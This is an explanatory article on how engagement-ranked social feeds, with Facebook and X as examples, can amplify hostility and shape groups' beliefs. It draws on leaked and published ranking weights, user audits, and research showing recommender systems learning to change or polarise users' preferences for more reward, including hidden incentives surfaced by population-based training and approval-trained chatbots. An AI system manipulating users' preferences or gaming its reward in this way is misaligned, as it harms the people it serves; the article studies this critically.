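# How engagement and persuasion algorithms can shape a group's beliefs and conflicts against its members' interests

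## What does it mean for an algorithm to work against a group's interests?

Social media companies use recommender systems, software that chooses which posts each person sees and in what order. A recommender system is a kind of optimiser, a system that chooses its actions to raise a measured score. A chatbot trained to win its users' approval is another. On social media, the score is based mostly on engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. An optimiser works against a group's interests when raising the score leaves the members worse off by their own standards, with beliefs, hostilities or goals that they would reject. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied how this might happen, and they still disagree about how often it does.

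In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the success of a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People ..." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti blamed a change that Facebook had made to its News Feed earlier that year, which rewarded posts for the comments and reactions they set off. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an article based on internal company documents, revealed the email. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed was losing traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists similarly concluded that the new formula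 amplified angry voices by giving heavy weight to reshared material.

Hagey and Horwitz report no survey of the people who replied to that post, so we can only guess whether they wanted it. Facebook surveyed users about their feeds in general in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality had dropped. Later the company asked people whether specific posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached a large audience, according to Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

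### How a feed works

The large platforms build their feeds in similar ways. X (formerly Twitter) has the easiest feed to understand because it has published code for its "For You" feed (X, 2026). When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, including recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the latter, it represents the user's history and every post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Meta describes a similar first step for Facebook, where the system collects all the recent posts a user could see.

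Prediction comes next. A neural network takes the user's record of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. They range from liking, replying and lingering to blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum then turns the fifteen probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

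The system gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It makes a few adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen, then sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. The user's response becomes part of the history the network uses to make its next predictions.

Much depends on the algorithm's weights, which outsiders seldom see. X's release does not appear to include them, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Some of Facebook's have leaked. According to a list CBS News took from an internal document, in 2018 a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare five, a comment 15, and a comment with a picture, video or link 30.

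Two invented posts illustrate the effect of that list's weights for likes and comments. A user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 1 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35. The same user has a 2 per cent chance of liking a provocative post about race and a 5 per cent chance of commenting on it, so that post scores 1 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.77. The provocative post ranks well above the photo, although the user is ten times less likely to like it. The calculation treats friendly and angry comments alike. On X, a block or a report would lower the post's score, but a user who only argues in the comments raises it.

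A platform that lives on advertising wants to keep people entertained and coming back, but that goal is too general to settle which post a given person should see now. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (Lasser and Poechhacker, 2025) explains that platforms use engagement, such as comments, as a proxy because it is a good predictor of how long people will stay. Ranking by engagement does keep people on a platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Most platforms also use other signals, such as scores for the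 quality of a post. Five of the seven used surveys about single posts, which ask, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Few users see such a survey, so platforms build models to predict the answers. One platform put the correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which is weak.

### What people do and what they say they want

Clicks are evidence of revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour seems to show they want, while surveys record stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. A feed that ranks by engagement treats revealed preferences as the true ones. Economists have often done the same, arguing that people's answers may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the questioner hopes to hear.

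What people engage with can differ from what they say they want only minutes later. In the survey for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone had engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. The test is a little biased toward finding a gap because it compares a hurried reaction with an unhurried one, though most people also scroll in a hurry.

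The gap is narrower on real feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, showed 806 American Twitter users the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets (a standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely answers differ from person to person). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's picks 0.18 SD lower. Both effects are small. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want in general but a worse one in politics, where groups form and come into conflict.

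### Polarisation and ordinary disagreement

This research often uses two measures of division. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on policies or facts. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. One can rise without the other, because neighbours can agree about taxes and still detest each other's party.

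Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the gap in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. At that rate, a three-degree shift in an experiment is equivalent to about five years of change.

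Disagreement and conflict are not harmful in themselves. Stray and colleagues call them a basic feature of democracy, and see a problem when disagreement turns into loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other. Scholars dispute how far such hostility leads to political violence or weakens support for democratic rules. A group with a real grievance may need conflict to resolve it, so a feed that reduced conflict by hiding the subject would also fail the group. Lasser and Poechhacker worry that rankings favouring posts approved by opposing sides may suppress controversial topics in this way. More conflict on a platform is therefore weak evidence of harm until we know what the group's members would say about it. A separate literature addresses what counts as a harmful change of belief.

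### Three ways for a group to lose

In the simplest case, an algorithm gives each member things that the member would reject on reflection, and the group's loss is the sum of its members' losses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this pattern in 2018. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, he said that people engage more with posts as they come closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Roose and colleagues reported that Facebook later tested a remedy, training a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moving those posts down. The feed improved by that standard, but people opened the app less often, so the company adopted a milder version that left more of the objectionable posts in place and did not reduce use. People may have opened the app less because the posts had been exploiting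 a reflex, or because they had enjoyed the posts while thinking them bad for everyone else. The survey could not rule out the second explanation, because users were judging whether posts were bad for the world, not for themselves.

A group can also lose when each member makes the best choice given what the others are doing, but all of them dislike the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, measured such a trap in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else carried on, and $47 to give up Instagram. But when asked about switching the app off for all participants at their university at once, the average user was willing to pay $24 to have this done for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Their answers could have real financial consequences, because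 the experimenters could draw a random price and hold participants to their choice. Many users said they stayed for fear of missing out.

The result is stronger for TikTok, where 60 per cent of users put a negative value on the app's existence, than for Instagram, where only 46 per cent did. Oddly, the order reversed when users were asked whether they would prefer a world without the app. 33 per cent of TikTok's users said they would, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram's. The participants were students, who are not typical users, and they were pricing whole platforms, so the experiment shows that people can be stuck in this way but not that ranking keeps them there.

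Political parties provide evidence about the effects of ranking. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the 2018 change had led it to move from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but "you use what works". Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report in which many parties, including some that had turned negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. If one party alone had stayed polite, it would only have lost its audience. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their negativity. Ordinary users may face a similar problem. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people post a more popular opinion than the one they hold, and some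 end up worse off than if everyone had posted sincerely.

In the remaining kind of loss, a group's shared goals give way to the goals of whoever runs the system. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions, and not just their tone, towards what did well on the platform. A party is supposed to press its members' views, but one that picks policies for their reach is partly serving Facebook's target for comments and shares, whether or not anyone at Facebook cares about the policy. A group's goals can also give way to those of the people who run its page. In 2019 Facebook found that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. These administrators were building an audience from people who had gathered around a shared identity.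 Cunningham and colleagues note that the administrators' main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

### Where the harm comes from

Any of these losses can arise by mistake, through a system's own learning, or by design. The cause matters because a better measure of what people want will fix a mistake but won't stop whoever controls the system from steering people deliberately.

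Value misspecification is the mistake of giving a system an objective that differs from what the people affected value. The standard example is Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Zuckerberg said that it would bring friends and family closer, and that he expected time on the site to fall. The company called its new score "meaningful social interactions" and counted comments heavily towards it. Quarrels produce comments, so they raised the score whether or not anyone at Facebook wanted them. Internal documents show that the company was also alarmed by a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. They also show that it kept the objective after staff had explained the problem, so it is hard to keep calling the objective an accident. In spring 2020 Facebook removed one of the boosts for widely reshared posts, but only for civic and health topics. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working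 on the issue, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced the score.

A system may also learn to change its users. The feed described above takes a person's tastes as given and predicts their next response. If the score instead counts responses over months, the system can raise it by finding posts that suit the user or by shifting the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The second is an induced preference shift, a change in what users want that the system's own choices cause. This differs from a feed misjudging what someone wants. For example, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that people on X who reply to posts at odds with their values may be training the algorithm to send more of them. They have not yet tested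 that mechanism causally, but even if it is right, the feed could fill with posts that users object to without their values changing.

Anyone with access to an algorithm's weights can steer a group deliberately, even if the algorithm learns nothing. Days after the American presidential election of November 2020, with false claims of fraud spreading on Facebook, Zuckerberg agreed to raise the weight on a secret internal score for the quality of news publishers. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had always meant the changes to be temporary. Most people would probably call the purpose good, but the feed helped determine what more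 than two billion people saw each day. Because the scores were secret, readers of Breitbart or Occupy Democrats could not have told from the feed why those pages appeared less often.

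## Why does ranking by engagement favour hostile content?

Rewarding replies is enough to make a feed promote hostile posts, even if no one at the platform likes them, because people often reply to posts that annoy them. The system then treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same. This is a case of value misspecification, because the score measures replies rather than what users care about.

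A feed can favour hostile content even if its weights are less lopsided than the ones Facebook used in 2018. Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Post A is a friend's recipe, which the reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of replying to. Post B insults the reader's political party, and the reader has a 2 per cent chance of liking it and a 5 per cent chance of replying.

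Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20

Post B: 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.52

The insult ranks first. With a reply weight of w, the recipe (post A) scores 0.10 + 0.01w and the insult (post B) scores 0.02 + 0.05w, so the insult ranks higher whenever w is above 2. It would still outrank the recipe if the platform cut the reply weight by three quarters, from 10 to 2.5.

### The weights X has published

The ten-to-one ratio happens to match one in a real feed, X's. When X released its code in January 2026, it left out the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the release did little to explain how the site works. On 13 August X published a much larger release that included the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The main weights below come from *X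 published the real rules of reach* (2026) by Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, which copied them from the code.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that these weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. The weights also allow for how rare each action is. If people reply a tenth as often as they like, a reply weight ten times larger only makes the two terms equal on average. But a post that is unusually likely to draw replies, as insults tend to be, still gains a lot from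 a large reply weight.

The negative weights can undo this. With X's numbers, the recipe scores 0.10 and the insult 0.26. If the reader also has a 0.5% chance of tapping "not interested" on the insult, its score falls by 0.216 to 0.044, well below the recipe's. The penalty is large, but it depends on people using the button. If someone shows displeasure by arguing and never taps "not interested", the model will probably predict a low chance that they will tap it.

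In July 2026, X also began to boost posts from mutuals, meaning people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). The code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by a mutual, raising it from 5 to 20. If the friend with the recipe is a mutual, the recipe now scores 0.25, just below the insult's 0.26.

Some of these weights are already out of date. In 2023 Twitter, now X, weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like (13.5 against 0.5), according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Twitter had changed the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which warned that platforms often adjust such weights. Since August 2026 X has raised the weight for a like to 0.708 and made the weight for "not interested"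 more negative in several steps, most recently from −53.07 to −55.72 in a release after 24 November. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports have not changed. These later figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release.

The same release makes the feed check whether X's spam filter has labelled a post as fishing for replies. If it has, X says, the post's predicted replies do not count towards its rank. Mick thinks this is probably live but can't confirm it, because the last switch is missing from the public code. If it works, X has started to separate replies people want to write from replies they were baited into, though a sincere insult might still pass the filter.

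### What a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies the general problem of optimising a score that omits part of what people care about. In its model, a person values several features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the features, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

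The person may well gain at first, because the machine is producing things they want. But the machine can raise its score further by taking resources from features the objective omits and moving them to features it includes. It therefore keeps doing so until the omitted features are as low as they can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive conditions under which this process can make the person worse off without limit, even though the person valued everything in the objective.

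In a feed, the scarce resource is the top of the screen. If the score counts replies but not courtesy, the ranker can raise it by replacing a courteous post that gets few replies with a more provocative one. The model's assumptions fit real feeds only loosely, though. Some posts, such as news of a friend's baby, draw replies without any loss of courtesy. Most platforms also add quality scores or surveys to the formula, and none can optimise forever, because users who are miserable enough will leave. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the pressure, but not how far any feed has gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by revising the objective as results come in, which a platform can do if it is willing to act on what it learns.

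*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a well-meaning platform could get its objective wrong if it learned what users want only from their behaviour. In the paper's model, each user has a reflective self, which weighs the value of staying against other uses of the time, and an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it is tempting enough. The platform can observe what the user does but not which self did it.

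In a simplified version, again with invented numbers, the reflective self opens the app for news of friends, which is worth 5 units, and would then like to stop. But after each post, the impulsive self views another with probability p. The average number of extra posts is p/(1 − p), and each wastes 1 unit of time.

- If p is 0.5, the user sees one extra post on average and the visit is worth 4.
- If p is 0.8, the user sees four extra posts and the visit is worth 1.
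- If p is 0.9, the user sees nine extra posts and the visit is worth −4. The reflective self can see this coming and deletes the app.

A company that raised p step by step would see engagement climb and no sign of trouble until people quit. If it had instead shown users better news about their friends, engagement might also have climbed, and the users would have been happier. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that welfare can rise or fall as engagement increases, depending on which features of the content have changed, and that a platform can't tell which has happened from engagement data alone.

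The model is about wasted time and does not include anger. It explains hostile feeds only if hostile posts appeal more to the impulsive self than to the reflective one, which researchers have to check.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula is the best-known case of a misspecified score, because it rewarded quarrels as well as friendly contact. According to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz described, the company's researchers later reported that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts.

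Facebook's ranking formula at first gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post, 2021), Merrill and Oremus reported that the company's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

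That last result differs from that of Facebook's test of demoting posts that users called "bad for the world", which made people open the app less. Perhaps the angry face was a poor signal that harmed users without benefiting Facebook. It is harder to get a company to drop a signal that does bring people back.

### An audit of Twitter's choices

Facebook's evidence comes from inside the company, and outsiders can't replicate it. Milli and colleagues worked without Twitter's help when they compared its algorithm with a chronological feed in February 2023. A browser extension collected the tweets the algorithm selected and covered the screen so that participants couldn't read them in advance. The researchers then mixed these with the tweets from the chronological feed in random order and asked participants about each one. Because each participant judged both feeds (a within-subject design),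 differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds.

The political tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than those in the chronological set and more hostile towards the tweet author's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Such hostility appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 38 per cent of the chronological ones. The differences in anger were larger, with the algorithm's political tweets scoring 0.75 SD higher for the author's anger and leaving readers 0.37 SD angrier. As a check, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed differences in the same direction.

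After each political tweet, participants said whether it had made them feel better or worse about each side. The tweets the algorithm chose made them feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). These reactions to single tweets may fade. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on affective polarisation over a longer period.

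With the algorithm, readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to come back. The algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoked feelings, whether good or bad.

The engagement-ranked feed also exposed people to more of the other side, contrary to a common worry about social media. About 16 per cent of its political tweets came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed, which showed only accounts the reader followed. The share from the reader's own side barely differed (50 per cent against 48).

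Milli and colleagues then built a third feed, the "stated preference" timeline, from the same tweets. They scored each of the 20 or so tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the algorithm's feed.

But most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers also felt no better about the two sides with the new timeline than with Twitter's algorithm. A community that ranked its feed by what its members say they want might see less criticism of itself but about as many attacks on its rivals.

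The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring the less hostile one, hostility fell greatly without readers seeing more of their own side. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users (56 per cent Democratic against 43). Judging tweets one at a time in a survey is also not much like scrolling.

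### Replies and values on X

Epstein and colleagues asked whether the feed fits people's values, rather than whether they want to see a given post. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values gave each participant a profile across 19 values, from humility to hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how the researchers scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same values and compared them with the profile. A post that gloats over a beaten rival, for example, would be a poor match for someone who prizes tolerance and cares little for dominance.

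Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values. But the worse a post matched a user's values, the more likely the algorithm was to show it in their "For You" feed. Since people choose whom to follow, this contrast suggests that the mismatch comes from the ranking.

Ranking by engagement probably favours hostile content because of replies. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they replied to content that didn't. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of all interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common actions. Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch appeared in replies, so Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too broad.

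The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the mismatch. The best support for that explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had little reason to offer it. Responding to the study, he said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said this was no longer true, because the boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

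The explanation of the problem is more convincing than the fix. Bier described the change as a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large. The tenfold fall in ragebait is Bier's own figure. In August, an angry reply to a stranger still counted ten times as much as a like, so the change works by ranking friends' posts above strangers' provocations, and it also boosts friends who like to start arguments.

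The mismatch affected users of both parties, but the researchers wrote in Stuff that it was more extensive for Democrats. They don't know why. X may carry more right-wing material, which would give Democrats more to object to. Democrats may also be readier to reply to posts they dislike, which would lead the feed to show them more of those posts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often members of each party reply to equally objectionable posts. An observational study also can't rule out that the company deliberately tilted the feed. The timing matters too, because the data come from the weeks before a presidential election, when political posts were probably more common than usual.

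### Does the feed only mirror what users choose?

People's own taste for quarrels may explain some of the hostile content in their feeds. Studies that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or through links from other sites, although many people had earlier thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

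Both audits rule out the simplest version of this reply, that the extra hostility comes from whom people follow, because they compare the algorithm's picks with posts from accounts the same person chose to follow. People might still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to say so, so Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet separately. People rated the algorithm's political picks lower than the chronological ones, so the extra anger in political tweets was not something they said they wanted. The difference was small, though, and across all subjects combined, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks.

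In the stated-preference timeline, people rejected hostility towards their own side but accepted hostility towards the other, even when they had time to think. This conflicts with the model of two selves if we assume that the reflective self is the peaceable one. An earlier Facebook study by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan did fit that assumption. It defined groups by race or religion, and found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice. If so, a feed that perfectly matched people's reflective preferences would still contain a good deal of contempt for the other party.

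A reply can also be a considered choice. Someone may think it important to answer a false claim about vaccines, and still truthfully say that they don't want to see such claims. So a mismatch between people's values and their replies doesn't prove that they regret replying. They may object instead to being shown ten more such posts because they replied to one. The closest evidence on that point is a survey by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, in which American adults believed that social media platforms amplify negative and hostile content, and thought that platforms shouldn't.

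Over time, it also gets harder to tell what users have chosen. People tend to follow accounts that the feed has already shown them, so last year's ranking partly determines what appears in this year's chronological feed. Authors also learn to write what the ranking promotes. Either effect could make the audits understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm has already shaped the chronological feed they use for comparison.

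A more direct test is to let people set the ranking themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao, Epstein and colleagues (2026) let people choose how much weight a feed put on each value, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds matched the participants' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

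## Can a system gain by changing what people want?

A system that counts responses over months may gain by changing what people want, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A fanatical supporter of one football club will click on almost any post about it, while someone with mild and varied interests is hard to predict. If certain posts tend to turn mild interests into fanatical ones, the system can gain by showing those posts, even if the user clicks less at first.

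The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to present items the user likes (quoted in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, 2021). This oversimplifies how most feeds work, because whether a system gains from changing people depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards, and many rankers count only the next response.

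### One step or many

Feeds like X's rank each post by the responses it is likely to get, using a model trained to match records of past responses. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pinterest engineers, calls such systems "greedy one-step models". Their rankings don't account for whether a post will make the user more active next week.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training by trial and error that can give such credit. The system takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation, over and over. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the total reward over many steps. In a feed, the action is showing a post and the reward is engagement. The situation includes the user, whom earlier posts may have changed. A number called the discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much later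 rewards count:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the system myopic. If γ is close to 1, a click many steps later counts almost as much as a click now.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. A moderate user engages with half of the moderate posts in a feed. The same user engages with outraged posts only 30 per cent of the time, but three of them in a row turn the user into a partisan, who engages with partisan posts 80 per cent of the time. Over T rounds, the expected engagement is:

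- Moderate posts throughout: 0.5T
- Outrage first, then partisan posts: 0.9 + 0.8(T − 3)

Both strategies produce 2.5 engagements when T is 5. Over ten rounds, the outrage strategy produces 6.5 and the moderate strategy 5. Over thirty rounds, the totals are 22.5 and 15. A one-step system compares only 0.3 with 0.5, so it shows the moderate post every time. With discounting and no fixed end, the outrage strategy wins when 0.3 + 0.5γ³ is greater than 0.5, or when γ is above about 0.74.

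Three posts are far too few to change anyone's politics. If the change took n outraged posts, the system would gain only when T exceeded 5n/3, so a change that took 300 posts would need a horizon of more than 500. The system would also have to show outrage to enough moderate users, and follow them for long enough, to detect the pattern.

The calculation would be the same if three chess videos turned a bored user into a keen chess player. A long horizon rewards any change that makes people more engaged later, whether or not they would welcome the change. A long horizon can also correct some faults of one-step ranking, because a system that counts next month's visits loses reward if its clickbait drives people away.

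### When training reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that sticking to one-step prediction is not a fully reliable way for a company to avoid the problem. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A feed's inputs are its users, and these can change because individuals develop new interests or because some users leave and others stay. A news site full of inflammatory articles could get better at predicting clicks by driving moderate readers away, without changing anyone's mind.

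Krueger and colleagues distinguish the existence of an incentive from its effect on a learner. An incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and some training methods hide incentives that others reveal. The team built two very simple environments, called unit tests, to tell the methods apart.

In one test, a program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But whenever it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to guess. The program can accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later. The designers want it to predict the numbers well without influencing them, so it fails the test if it settles on guesses above 0.5.

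The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so a truly myopic program should always defect.

Programs with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that runs many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies their learning settings. Many programs now failed, although the reward had not changed. Copies that happened to cooperate made their own next round easier, so they scored well and survived selection. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent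 selection.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can also reveal the incentive without selection. Krueger and colleagues tested it with γ at 0 and no population. In three runs out of five, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperative rounds tended to follow one another. The method therefore wrongly credited the current move with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

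This could matter for real feeds because companies also select among rankers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou combine one-step predictions in a formula and choose its settings by automated search. If a company keeps whichever settings produce the most engagement over several weeks, it may favour settings that change users, even though the model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this. They note that population-based training has more control than most such methods because it copies the model's learned parameters as well as its settings, so an ordinary settings search probably has a weaker effect.

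Their last experiment simulated a news site. At each step, a small neural network chose the type of article for the top of the page and tried to predict the user's click. The researchers assumed that seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and that users came back more often if the top article suited them. These assumptions made some change in the users inevitable, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would add to it.

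Over 20 trials, the network's accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience also changed faster, typically narrowing to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did, and the reason may be that a weak recommender can't exploit its influence.

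Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has made. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some cases with small populations, but it did not work well on the simulated news site. They also point out that the underlying problem can arise wherever human feedback is the reward, which would include chatbots trained on their users' approval.

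### Polarising a user early

Krueger and colleagues' news site had no political content, but Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a feed of political articles in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* and found that a long-horizon recommender learned to polarise its users. They began with a causal influence diagram, which charts a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the rewards that follow.

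They explain the diagram with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions, and a recommendation can affect later rewards by two routes:

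recommendation → record of clicks → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later record of clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use only the upper route, but if changing users' opinions increases the reward, the lower route gives the system an incentive to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when this incentive exists. They say a system "exploits" tampering when its policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' opinions. Almost any feed that learns from clicks and optimizes for long-term reward could meet the first definition. Exploitation is much harder to establish because it requires comparing the system's policy with one learned in a hypothetical world.

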